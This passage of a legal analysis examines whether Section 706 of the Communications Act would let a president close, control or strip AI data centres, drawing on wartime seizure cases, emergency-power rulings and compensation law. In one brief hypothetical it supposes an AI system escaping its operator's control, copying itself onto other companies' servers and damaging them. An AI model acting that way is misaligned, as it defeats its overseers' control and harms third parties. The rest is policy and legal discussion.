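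The same order called for a national resilience strategy within 90 days. The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026, about a year late. It mentions neither section 706 nor Executive Order 13618, and calls for the government to "partner with private sector leaders" who can keep services going during a crisis. That fits better with voluntary cooperation than with seizure, but a strategy document does not limit a president's powers under a statute.

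### What the regulations mean by a wartime emergency

The regulations' definition of a "wartime emergency" is circular, since it refers back to section 706. It is in the chapter that contains the rules of OSTP and the National Security Council. People sometimes attribute it to the FCC because the FCC's rules are in the same title, though in a separate chapter.

Other definitions in that chapter are broad. According to the eCFR, "telecommunications" includes signals sent by wire, radio, optical "or other electromagnetic systems". "Telecommunications resources" include private equipment, facilities, systems and services, and the people who work on them. A government lawyer could cite these definitions to argue that officials have long planned to draw on private networks of every kind, including optical fibre.

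The definitions are meant to help officials plan, and Congress did not write them into section 706, so they would not settle whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication.

A federal regulation, *47 C.F.R. Part 202*, names the OSTP director as the "single point of authority" for wartime functions under section 706, specifically for allocating and using "surviving resources". The word "surviving" suggests that officials had in mind an attack, perhaps a nuclear one, that had already destroyed much of the network. A department might then need to take over a working switching centre to keep the government in contact with the country. Taking over an undamaged AI data centre because of what the company might do with its chips would be a very different use of the power.

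The regulations are more specific about radio stations, which in a wartime emergency are "subject to closure if considered a threat to national security", according to the eCFR. Because the rule refers to radio stations, it does not directly apply to a building that communicates by fibre.

### Priority services and internet traffic

Some programmes give the government priority on commercial networks even in peacetime. Under the Telecommunications Service Priority system, companies must install and repair important lines before others. If a storm cuts the lines to an air traffic control centre and a shopping mall, for example, the control centre's lines may be repaired first. A second programme, Wireless Priority Service, helps emergency officials make calls when mobile networks are busy.

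The FCC briefly interpreted section 706 in an older appendix on the first programme, published in the Code of Federal Regulations. It based the programme on its ordinary authority over common carriers, but added that the president's war powers could replace that authority and expand it to cover "non-common carrier telecommunication services".

That is hard to reconcile with the priority clause, which applies only to carriers. The FCC may have been thinking of the wire clause, which does not have that limit, or of section 706 as a whole. Either way, it supports a government that wants to give orders to a private network. It gives less support for applying the power to cloud computing, because the FCC was still talking about telecommunications services.

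In *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2020), the FCC proposed to update its priority rules by removing old requirements that might get in the way of internet-based technology. It adopted the changes in May 2022. The final rules, in *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022), explicitly allow priority for internet-based services that carry voice, data and video.

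Most of this priority service is voluntary. Telecompetitor's *FCC updates priority service rules for first responders* reports that companies may give eligible users priority for data, video and internet-based calls, but do not have to. They must still give priority when installing and repairing wired lines. A data centre that an agency depends on could therefore get its fibre repaired first, but the network company would decide whether to prioritise the traffic on it.

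The review shows that the FCC sees value in networks prioritising internet traffic in an emergency. It is much weaker evidence that a president could order them to do so under section 706. The FCC was changing peacetime programmes, and it made priority for internet services voluntary, which avoided the question of whether it could force broadband companies to provide it. The rules also do not cover what happens inside a data centre once the traffic arrives.

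### FEMA and public warnings

In its training text, FEMA treats section 706 as the basis for rules under which radio, television and mobile phone companies help deliver government alerts to the public. It describes the section as giving the president "access to commercial communications" in a disaster or other national emergency.

Access of this kind is much milder than seizure, because the phone company still owns and runs its network when a flood warning reaches every phone in a county. The three industries FEMA lists all use radio, so its description fits the radio clause better than the priority clause it names. FEMA does not mention the internet or data centres, and a training text would carry little weight in court even if it did.

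### Draft orders prepared in secret

The government may have said more about section 706 in secret than in public. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, for a president to use in an extreme crisis. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, obtained more than 500 pages about these documents from the George W. Bush Presidential Library and describes what it found in *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022).

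The pages come from the Bush administration's reviews in 2004, 2006 and 2008. At least one of the drafts under review would have put section 706 into effect, and it seems to predate Bush's presidency. The administration apparently added three more drafts on the same subject. It added eight documents overall, bringing the total to 56, so communications may have accounted for a large share of the additions.

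The wording of the drafts is still secret. The George W. Bush Library withheld another 6,000 pages because they are classified. *Binder* (2022), one of the library's lists of withheld papers, records several draft executive orders with summaries and comments, but gives only their type and number. According to the Brennan Center, no such document has ever leaked, and no president has used one.

In a few handwritten notes, an official at the National Security Council described the statute as "very broad" and noted that it went further than the common carriers under the FCC's jurisdiction. The notes agree with the 1941 committee report and the FCC's old appendix. Officials in three periods thought that the president's emergency power extended beyond telephone companies and other carriers, which makes it harder for a cloud company to argue that the section does not cover private networks.

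The released notes do not show that the official thought section 706 covered the internet, let alone computers in a data centre, or that the Bush administration had adopted that view. "Very broad" might have referred to the number of companies the section covers, the range of orders a president can give, or both. The connection to the internet comes from the Brennan Center, which reasonably warns that a president "might interpret" wire communication to include it.

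A formal opinion from the Justice Department would be better evidence. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows, and agencies normally treat its opinions as binding. The Bush records show that the office was revising another of the drafts in 2008 after a Supreme Court ruling, apparently one on detention without trial. It may well have reviewed the communications drafts too. The office does not publish all its opinions, so an unpublished one on section 706 and the internet could exist.

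## What counts as war or a threat of war, and whether courts would review it

Congress never defined "war" or "threat of war" in the Communications Act. The priority clause requires a war, while the wire clause can apply during a war or a threat of war. An owner trying to stop the seizure of a data centre could argue that the president had misjudged the danger, or that the statute does not cover the building. Courts have been much more willing to consider the second kind of argument.

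### Whether Congress has to declare war

Congress last declared war in June 1942. If the priority clause required a declaration, no president could have used it during the wars in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq.

Section 706 does not appear to require a declaration of war. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country, refers to a "declared war", but Congress left the word "declared" out of section 706. The wire clause is clearer still, because it covers a threat of war, which comes before any declaration. The Supreme Court has also long accepted that wars can exist without a declaration. In *Bas v. Tingy* (1800) it treated an undeclared naval conflict with France as a limited kind of war, and in the *Prize Cases* (1863) it upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports.

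A carrier resisting a priority order could point to the 1947 law that ended the wartime powers. According to the U.S. Code, that law set an end date for "any state of war theretofore declared by Congress", which suggests that Congress was thinking of declared wars. But Congress was winding up the Second World War, so it naturally referred to that war's declarations.

Military courts have differed on whether the phrase "in time of war" requires a formal declaration. In 1953 the highest military court held that the undeclared Korean War qualified, in the case of a soldier tried for sleeping on guard duty. In 1970 it required a declaration before the Army could try a civilian contractor in Vietnam. The judges were evidently more cautious when a civilian's rights were at stake, and a court might be equally cautious about an order to a private company.

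The Act's history is little help. At a 1929 hearing on a forerunner of the Act, Senator Clarence Dill said that the president "has complete power any way in time of war", as quoted in Conaty's article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Dill was unsure how the provision would work in peacetime, and an Army general replied only that one would have to weigh both sides carefully.

Sustained combat between American forces and another country's forces probably counts as war under the priority clause, even without a declaration, but a single air strike probably does not.

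### Cyberattacks and AI systems

A court would probably start with what "war" meant when Congress passed the Act. A legal treatise that a federal judge quoted in 1919 defined it as a "contention between two or more states through their armed forces". Under that definition, a foreign military's cyberattack could be an act of war if it destroyed power stations or disabled air defences, and good evidence that such an attack was coming could count as a threat of war. A criminal gang's ransomware attack would not qualify, however much damage it did.

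Most hacking by governments falls between those cases. Countries have long spied on each other without treating it as war. Conaty points out that attack and defence are also hard to tell apart in cyber operations, which makes it harder to say when a war has begun.

The wire clause is a poor fit for an AI system that its operator can no longer control. If a company's AI system began copying itself onto other companies' servers and damaging them, the danger might be as serious as many wars, but no country would be fighting the United States. Congress included "public peril or disaster" in the radio clause but not in the wire clause, which is strong evidence that a dangerous accident alone does not trigger the wire clause.

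The government would have a stronger argument if a foreign military were directing the system, or if the system were attacking another country's networks from American soil and that country threatened to strike back. In the second case there would be a real threat of war "involving the United States", even if neither government wanted war.

The *Prize Cases* show that the enemy does not have to be a recognised foreign government, since the United States never recognised the Confederacy as one. But a rebel army is much closer to the treatise's definition than a computer program is.

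### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 probably met the priority clause's trigger while American forces were fighting. The wire clause also required the president to proclaim that a state or threat of war existed. An order to attack, a televised speech or a report to Congress under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 would not obviously count as such a proclamation.

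A ceasefire would not necessarily end either power. The priority clause lasts for the "continuance of a war", and a court could hold that a ceasefire only suspends a war. Undeclared wars often end without a peace treaty, so it could be unclear for years whether this one was over. Under the wire clause, a president could proclaim a threat of renewed fighting, and the power would last for up to six months after that threat ended.

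Neither clause requires any connection between the enemy and the facility the president wants to use. A president could cite a war with Iran as the trigger and take over a data centre in Ohio because of worries about the AI system inside it, as long as the president deemed this necessary for national security and defence. The owner would probably call the war a pretext, but the older cases suggest that many judges would refuse to consider that argument.

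### The telephone and cable cases

The best precedents for deference to the president come from the government's takeover of telephone and cable lines at the end of the First World War. Congress had let President Wilson act "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense", which is close to the wording of section 706.

In January 1919 South Dakota sued several telephone companies to stop them from charging rates that the Postmaster General had set, which were higher than state law allowed. The state's courts ruled in its favour, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). The state had argued that conditions in 1918 did not justify a federal takeover, and had questioned the president's motives. Chief Justice Edward White replied that this was a complaint about "a mere excess or abuse of discretion", which judges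 had no power to correct.

Conaty overstates the decision in reading it as giving presidents vast authority to define "war". Congress had declared war on Germany in April 1917, and nobody disputed that the war existed. The only question the Court refused to second-guess was whether the war made the takeover necessary.

The U.S. Supreme Court did decide what the law covered. South Dakota argued that Congress had given Wilson only limited control of the lines, but the justices examined the text, and what officials and Congress had done since, and concluded that he could take complete control. They also held that a proviso protecting the states' "lawful police regulations" did not let states set telephone rates. Subsection (f) of section 706 repeats that proviso almost word for word, so a state probably could not set the prices that a department charged for a data centre's services.

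The telephone companies in that case did not resist the takeover. They had agreed contracts for compensation and told the court that they had no interest in the dispute. The owner of a seized data centre might resist, as the cable companies did in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson* (1919).

Wilson signed the order on cables before the armistice of November 11, 1918, but the government did not seize the companies' cables until November 16. The companies sued, arguing that the fighting was over and that they were already providing the best service their cables could give. Judge Learned Hand, of the federal trial court in New York, dismissed the case. He reasoned that Congress could have given the president the cables outright, so it could also let him choose when to take them. Under the resolution, the president's "conclusion is the single condition".

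Hand admitted that the companies' allegations would have been strong enough for a trial if courts could review necessity at all. He also accepted that a president might seize property for purposes Congress had not intended, but thought that even then "the relief is not from judges". He held that the armistice only suspended the fighting and that a war normally continues until a peace treaty.

Hand did set one limit: the property had to be suitable for some duty that the Constitution gives the president. A data centre could easily meet that test, because modern armed forces depend on computing. But Hand was considering which powers Congress could give the president, rather than which it had given him. The resolution named marine cables, so he never had to decide whether it covered them.

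His opinion also carries less authority than the South Dakota ruling. The government returned the cables while the companies were appealing, so in June 1919 the U.S. Supreme Court treated the dispute as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

Access Now, a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that courts would defer to a president today on what counts as a threat of war or a state of public peril. That prediction is reasonable, but the 1919 cases give much less reason to expect deference on whether a server is part of a facility for wire communication.

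### The steel mills

The best-known case on the other side is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the undeclared war in Korea, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that the armed forces could not do without steel. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

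Truman did not rely on any statute that authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize factories during labour disputes and decided against it. The Court did not need to find that Truman had exaggerated the emergency, because a real emergency would not have given him a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution had granted.

The government would place the seizure of a data centre in the first of Justice Jackson's three categories, where a president acts with Congress's approval and courts presume that the action is valid. But a judge must first decide whether Congress approved it. If section 706 does not cover data centres, the order falls outside that category and loses the presumption. Using the presumption to interpret the statute would therefore be circular.

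The order would then fall into one of Jackson's other two categories. The government would probably argue for the second, which covers cases where Congress has been silent, because Congress had no view on data centres in 1942. The owner would argue for the third, where a president acts against what Congress wants, because Congress listed the facilities a president may take and attached conditions. The owner's argument is strongest for servers under the radio clause, because Congress deliberately narrowed the clause in 1951 to cover fewer devices.

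In either category the president would have to rely mainly on commander-in-chief powers. While American soldiers were fighting in Korea, Jackson wrote that commanding the Army and Navy did not make Truman commander of the country's industries.

### Why a judge might defer on one question and not another

*Youngstown* and the 1919 cases can be reconciled because they involved different disputes. In the 1919 cases, Congress had plainly authorised the government to take telephone lines and cables, and the companies and states mostly disputed whether the takeover was necessary. The dispute in *Youngstown* was about whether anyone had given Truman the power to take steel mills in 1952.

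Courts have good reasons to defer to a president on whether war is likely and whether a seizure would help. The evidence may be secret, the decision may be urgent, and Congress chose the words "if he deems it necessary". These reasons don't apply to whether AI chips are "incidental" to transmission, which a judge can decide from public information about how a data centre works. Congress also did not write the wire clause to cover whatever building the president deems to be a communications facility.

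"Threat of war" is harder to classify, because applying it requires both interpreting the statute and judging events. The same difficulty arose in 2025, when President Trump used the Alien Enemies Act against members of a Venezuelan gang.

### The Alien Enemies Act cases

The Alien Enemies Act applies during a declared war, or when a foreign government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". In March 2025 Trump proclaimed that the gang Tren de Aragua was committing or threatening such an incursion or invasion at the direction of Venezuela's government. The Justice Department argued that courts could not question that claim.

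In *Trump v. J.G.G.* (April 2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could review "questions of interpretation and constitutionality" under the Alien Enemies Act. The phrase comes from *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), which otherwise helps the government. In *Ludecke*, three years after Germany surrendered, the justices refused to overrule President Truman's view that the war was still going on.

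Two of the three judges in the Fifth Circuit's *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2025) used that distinction to rule against the president. They accepted all of Trump's findings of fact, including the disputed one that the Venezuelan government was directing the gang. But they decided that those facts did not amount to an invasion or predatory incursion as Congress understood the words in 1798. An invasion, for example, required an act of war by a military force. The judges added that the president had to describe what was happening, so merely announcing an invasion would not have been enough.

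Suppose a president proclaimed a threat of war because foreign hackers were using an American company's AI system to steal from banks. A judge who followed the Fifth Circuit would accept the president's account of the hacking, but might still hold that theft from banks is not a threat of war.

The judges also relied on *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932). The governor of Texas had declared an insurrection in the state's oil fields and used troops to limit oil companies' production. The Supreme Court accepted his judgement that an emergency existed, but found no military need to restrict production. The owner of a data centre could use *Sterling* to argue that even a real threat of war does not justify every seizure. The government would answer that in section 706 Congress left the president to decide whether a seizure is necessary.

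Section 706 also gives the government a better argument than the Alien Enemies Act does for limiting review of whether a war or threat of war exists. Under the Alien Enemies Act, the war or invasion must exist and the president must proclaim it. Section 706's wire clause takes effect "upon proclamation by the President that there exists" a state or threat of war, so the proclamation itself may be the only condition. If so, a judge would check little more than whether the president had issued one. The priority clause, which grants the section's mildest power, has no such wording and requires an actual war, so a court may find it easier to review whether the conditions for that power are met than whether the conditions for seizure are.

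The *W.M.M.* ruling is no longer a precedent. The Fifth Circuit vacated it on September 30, 2025 so that all the court's judges could rehear the case. On August 13, 2026 the court dismissed the appeal as moot because the government had removed the three named men under ordinary immigration law. Steve Vladeck, a law professor, thinks the government deliberately avoided a ruling because it expected to lose. He points out that no binding decision prevents a president from trying the same theory again.

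The government ended the cable case in 1919 by returning the property. It could likewise return a data centre before an appeals court ruled, which would leave the meaning of section 706 undecided.

Temporary court orders did prove effective, however. On April 19, 2025, the Supreme Court barred the government from removing a group of detainees in Texas while their case continued. According to Vladeck, every public indication is that the government has removed nobody under the Act since March 15, 2025. A company that went to court quickly might keep control of its data centre in the same way, without a final ruling on the president's powers.

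### The tariff case

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the clearest recent example of judges limiting an emergency power without questioning the emergency. Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The government argued courts could not review the declarations. The majority did not decide whether the emergencies were real, because it held that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

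Some of the reasoning would help the owner of a data centre. The majority treated the fact that no president had found a tariff power in the 1977 law as strong evidence that the power did not exist. Similarly, no president is publicly known to have used the wire clause against computers in more than 80 years, although few data centres existed for much of that time.

The government had also argued that a power to ban imports must include the milder power to tax them. The majority answered that tariffs were "different in kind, not degree". By the same reasoning, a power to close a data centre might not include a power to make its owner change an AI model or pay a fee.

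The ruling also makes it harder for a president to use *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) to argue that section 706 covers data centres in spirit if its words do not. In that case the Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, although the text of the 1977 law did not authorise it. It did so partly because Congress had generally accepted broad presidential action in such crises. The Court has now called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

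The government could distinguish the tariff case fairly easily. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Section 706 is a wartime law that expressly authorises the "use or control" of private property. The dispute over a data centre would be about which property the law covers.

Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices went further and refused to exempt emergency laws from the major questions doctrine. They quoted Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". That part of the opinion is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

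The tariffs stayed in force until the final decision because the lower courts had paused their own rulings against them. Importers therefore paid for about a year, starting in February 2025, under orders that the president had no authority to give. Truman held the steel mills for less than two months. A company that challenged the seizure of its data centre could wait as long as either, depending on whether a judge was willing to block the order at the start.

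### How Congress could end the power

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires presidents who declare a national emergency to publish the declaration and name the legal powers they will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

This rarely works against a president who wants to keep an emergency going. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. Roberts noted in the tariff case that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 law are still in effect, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis.

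The 1976 Act applies to the radio clause when a president relies on a national emergency. It probably also applies when a president relies on a "public peril or disaster", because the next phrase, "or other national emergency", implies that perils and disasters are national emergencies. A president might try to avoid the Act by proclaiming a threat of war under the radio clause instead. The Act does not apply to the priority clause, which requires a war.

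The wire clause does not mention a national emergency, so the 1976 Act probably does not apply to it. If it doesn't, a proclamation of a threat of war would not lapse after a year, and a president who never declared the threat over could keep the power indefinitely.

The wire clause has its own check, the concurrent resolution, but the Supreme Court made it doubtful in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Attorney General had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa. The House of Representatives reversed that decision under a statute that let either house of Congress do so. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

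A concurrent resolution must pass both houses but does not go to the president. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed a ruling against a veto that required votes in both houses, without issuing an opinion. Congress responded in 1985 by changing the National Emergencies Act, which had also relied on concurrent resolutions, but it did not change the wire clause.

Supporters of the check could argue that it is a time limit on a power Congress had delegated to the president, and so differs from a veto of something the president has already done. Similar clauses were familiar in the 1940s. The Lend-Lease Act of 1941 contained one, and President Roosevelt signed the act but wrote in a private memorandum that he thought the clause was unconstitutional. After *Chadha*, most judges would probably agree with him.

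An owner might then argue that the whole wire clause should be struck down, because Congress would not have granted such a large power without a way to take it back. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the separability provision in the U.S. Code keeps the rest of the Communications Act in force if a court strikes down one part. The president would probably keep the power, and Congress would then need a new law to end it.

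Congress could also end a declared war. It ended the state of war with Germany by joint resolution in October 1951, and the Supreme Court held the next year that this had also ended the president's power to remove German citizens under the Alien Enemies Act. A similar resolution could end a president's power under the priority clause in a declared war. But it would be less effective against the wire clause, because the president could respond by proclaiming a new threat of war.

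### Orders aimed at speech

The First Amendment still applies in wartime, so a court could block an order to close a data centre even if it accepted that there was a threat of war and that section 706 covered the data centre. The decision would depend largely on why the government wanted to close it.

A president who closed a data centre because of what its customers were publishing would almost certainly lose in court. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War while American troops were still fighting there. The government must meet a very heavy burden to block publication in advance. The usual example of something it could block is the sailing date of a troop ship. The telephone and cable cases of 1919 offer the government little help here because neither dealt with free speech.

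The government would have a much stronger argument if it seized an AI training cluster because it needed the chips. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the state was not acting against the books. The company might reply that training an AI model is itself expression, a question the Court has not decided.

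Closing a cloud region falls between those cases. Even if the government wanted to stop only one customer, it would silence thousands of others. A dispute from 2020 shows how a court might respond. President Trump declared a national emergency and ordered bans on the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, according to Access Now. The next month a federal judge in California blocked the WeChat ban because it raised serious First Amendment questions and many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021.

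Courts do give weight to national security in such cases. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The justices accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on Americans. But Congress had named TikTok in that law, whereas a president using section 706 would rely on general wording from 1942.

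A president also cannot avoid the First Amendment by using threats instead of a formal order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. That would probably rule out the threats against mobile networks that Joyce worries about. A company would still have to sue, though, and one that depended on government contracts might comply instead.

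The Communications Act also has a narrower protection. Conaty notes that section 326 forbids the FCC to censor radio communications. Under subsection (g), a president therefore could not use section 706 to write censorship into the radio rules. Neither provision restricts what a department does once it controls a building. If officials took over a data centre for military reasons and then removed customers who criticised the war, those customers would have to rely on the First Amendment.

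## What an order against a data centre could do and what it would cost

Suppose that courts accept that the wire clause covers a whole data centre campus, including its AI chips. One large technology company owns the campus. It runs cloud services for thousands of customers in the first building and trains its AI models in the second. In the third, a bank and a hospital group rent locked rooms for their own servers. Four carriers bring in fibre, and diesel generators provide backup power.

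The president would proclaim a threat of war and deem action against the data centre necessary for national security and defence. Under the existing delegation, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy could then carry out most of the remaining steps, including working out how much the government owes. Congress did not require a warrant, a hearing or notice to the owner.

### Closing the campus

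An order to close would go to the company, and anyone who willfully disobeyed it would risk criminal penalties. The company's own staff would shut the machines down, so the government would not have to run anything. Ideally the shutdown would take several hours, so that databases could finish writing and the AI cluster could save its progress.

Congress never explained what "closing" means for a facility that does more than carry communications. A company running a data centre might disconnect the fibre and argue that this closed the site as a facility for wire communication, while the AI chips inside kept training models. Officials who wanted the chips to stop would have to say so in the order, and the company could then challenge that part.

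The bank and the hospital group would go offline too, although nobody had accused them of anything. Cloud customers with copies of their systems in another region could switch to those, but the rest would have to wait.

The government could reduce the disruption by closing the campus in stages, as it did with the country's gold mines in 1942 under different wartime powers. Section 706 doesn't require staged closure or the other concessions in the 1942 order, which the U.S. Supreme Court reprinted in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). The War Production Board gave the mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop almost everything else. It exempted small mines, let owners maintain their buildings and machinery, and heard hardship appeals.

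### Removing the equipment

The wire clause allows the closing of a facility "and the removal therefrom of its apparatus and equipment". The "and" suggests that removal is an extra step after closure, not a separate power. Congress did not say who should remove the equipment or where it should go. A full rack of AI chips can weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling, so once removed it is useless until someone installs it in another suitable building.

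A difference in wording could make it harder for the government to use the chips elsewhere. In the U.S. Code, the radio clause allows a department to control a station "and/or" its equipment, but the wire clause says only "and". The company could argue that a department may run the campus with the chips in it, but may not move the chips to a military base and use them there. The government might reply that the power to remove equipment would be odd if officials could not then use what they removed.

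The clause refers to the facility's own equipment, which arguably excludes the bank's servers, but the bank might still have to move them quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court described a similar move in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945). On June 8, 1942, the government obtained a court order for immediate possession of space that General Motors was using. The company removed its property and tore down bins and fixtures so that the government could move in by June 19. A bank with live accounts on its servers would probably need much longer than 11 days.

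### Putting a department in control

The clause allows "any department of the Government" to take control, and the machines can keep running if one does. The Defense Department and the Energy Department, which has its own supercomputers, would be obvious choices, but neither would know the campus well.

The government faced the same problem when it seized most of the country's coal mines in May 1943 to avert a strike, and solved it by keeping the managers. According to the U.S. Court of Claims' decision in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950), officials appointed one company's president as Operating Manager of its own mine and told him to keep running it. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1951 decision in the case noted that mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents. Every mine also had to fly the American flag and display placards reading "United States Property!"

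The manager of a seized data centre might notice little difference until the department asked for something the company would have refused, such as handing over the AI cluster to a military project.

Controlling the building would not be enough to give officials access to the servers, however. Cloud companies manage their sites with software and staff in other cities, and a server may check with a central system before it lets anyone log in. Without the administrator passwords, officials would have to order the company to provide access. The company might answer that the systems that grant access are in a different facility, which the order does not cover.

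The department would also take over the data centre's customers. It could keep serving them, as the Postmaster General kept connecting telephone calls in 1918, or remove them to free up machines, since the section gives them no right to continued service.

### Data, software and model weights

Congress let a department control a facility's "apparatus and equipment" but did not mention data, software or model weights. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

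The government's case is strongest for the software that makes the machines work. A department cannot use a router without its software, so a power to use the router must include a power to run that software. This reasoning does not extend to customers' files, because a department can operate a storage array without reading what is on it.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also protects those files. It generally requires officials to get a warrant or another legal order before they make a provider hand over customers' messages, and section 706 contains no exception to it. A department that took over a data centre might argue that it had become the provider and so needed no order. I doubt that argument would succeed, because the Fourth Amendment limits government searches regardless of who runs the building.

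If the campus is already running a model to answer questions, the department could say that continuing to run it is simply using the facility as it found it. Copying the model's weights to a government computer would be much harder to justify. Keeping that copy after returning the campus would also let the government benefit from the seizure indefinitely, despite the time limit in subsection (g). The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the company could demand payment for the weights as well as for the machines.

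If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key outside the data centre, a department that controls the disks cannot read the files.

### Whether staff would have to work

Section 706 does not mention labour. The definition of wire communication includes "services", but Congress left that word out when it listed what a department may control. An owner could therefore argue that a department may take over the equipment but not the staff who maintain it. The government would point to the criminal penalties for disobeying an order.

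An order to hand over a password is probably enforceable, but an order to come to work every day for six months is much more doubtful. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude and would probably protect an engineer who resigned.

A court might be able to stop a strike at a seized data centre. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against striking coal miners, after the government had seized the mines again. The Court later said the seizure had made the mines government facilities "as if the Government held full title and ownership". For the purposes of that dispute, the miners were government employees. But a court cannot make a specialist stay in the job, and a few dozen resignations could hurt an AI cluster more than they would have hurt a coal mine.

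### What the government would pay for control

Subsection (e) requires the president to work out "just compensation" for use or control and certify the amount to Congress, which must then appropriate the money. An owner who rejects the amount gets 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest of what the property's use was worth.

Suppose the department uses 100,000 AI chips for 125 days, or 300 million chip-hours. The president values each chip-hour at about $1.33, the rate a customer might pay on a long contract, and certifies $400 million in compensation. The owner says that short-term customers were paying $2 an hour and claims $600 million. These prices are invented, but the two sides could easily disagree in this way.

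The owner can accept $400 million. If it refuses, the government pays $300 million, 75 per cent of the certified sum, and the owner must sue for the other $300 million. A claim of that size would go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. If the judge valued the use at $500 million, the owner would receive another $200 million. If the judge valued it at $350 million, the owner would receive only $50 million more and would have done better to accept the offer. An owner who needs cash is therefore under pressure to settle.

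The president's compensation figure does not bind the courts. In *United States v. New River Collieries Co* (1923), a dispute over coal that the government had requisitioned, the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts set just compensation and that the market price is the right measure where there is one. Chips have a rental market, but hardly anybody sells the weights of a leading AI model, so a court would find them far harder to price.

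Congress set no deadline for the certificate or for the appropriation. A Congress that opposed the takeover might refuse to vote the money, but the owner could still sue, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A permanent fund pays most court judgments against the United States, so an owner who won would not usually need another vote in Congress. The wait could be long, though. The Supreme Court decided the Pewee case in 1951, eight years after the government seized the mine, and an AI chip may be obsolete within four years.

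*Pewee* also shows how little an owner may get if the business was losing money. The company lost $36,128.96 while the government had the mine, and the lower court awarded it $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the court attributed to government operation. All nine justices agreed that the government had taken the mine, but they split over the losses. Four thought that the government should normally bear the losses of a business it runs. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, thought it should pay only for losses that it caused, and four dissenters would have awarded nothing. An AI company that was already losing money on its campus should expect to recover the extra costs that the department imposed, but perhaps not the rest of its losses.

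A cloud company could also claim compensation for customers who leave because of a seizure and never come back. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court required the government to pay for the damage to the company's customer base.

Customers are in a weaker position. The bank might recover something for its rented room, since General Motors was also a tenant. But an ordinary cloud customer, such as a shop whose website went down, has only a contract and would probably get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of the steel got no compensation.

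### Whether the government would pay for closure

Section 706 provides compensation only for "use or control", so an owner whose data centre the government merely closed would have to seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

The gold mine case is the closest precedent, and it favours the government. The mines stayed subject to the closing order until June 1945, and their owners claimed this was a taking of their right to mine. The Court disagreed, stressing that the government "did not occupy, use, or in any manner take physical possession" of the mines. The government wanted scarce equipment and skilled miners to go to more important work, much as a president today might want an AI campus to stop using electricity that weapons factories need.

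Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* because he thought the order was a temporary taking and the owners deserved payment. The lower court had found that the order's real aim was to push gold miners into other mines, not to control the supply of equipment.

Later rulings slightly improve an owner's chance of compensation. In *Yuba Natural Resources Inc v. United States*, a federal appeals court accepted that the government can take property without occupying it if it has "destroyed the owner's use and enjoyment". An order that singled out one campus would also look less like general wartime regulation than the earlier order to a whole industry did. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so an owner could not count on payment for a closure of a few months.

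Removing equipment is easier to classify as a taking if the government keeps it. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that the government must pay when it physically takes movable goods. If the company had to store its own chips instead, the government would argue that it had taken nothing.

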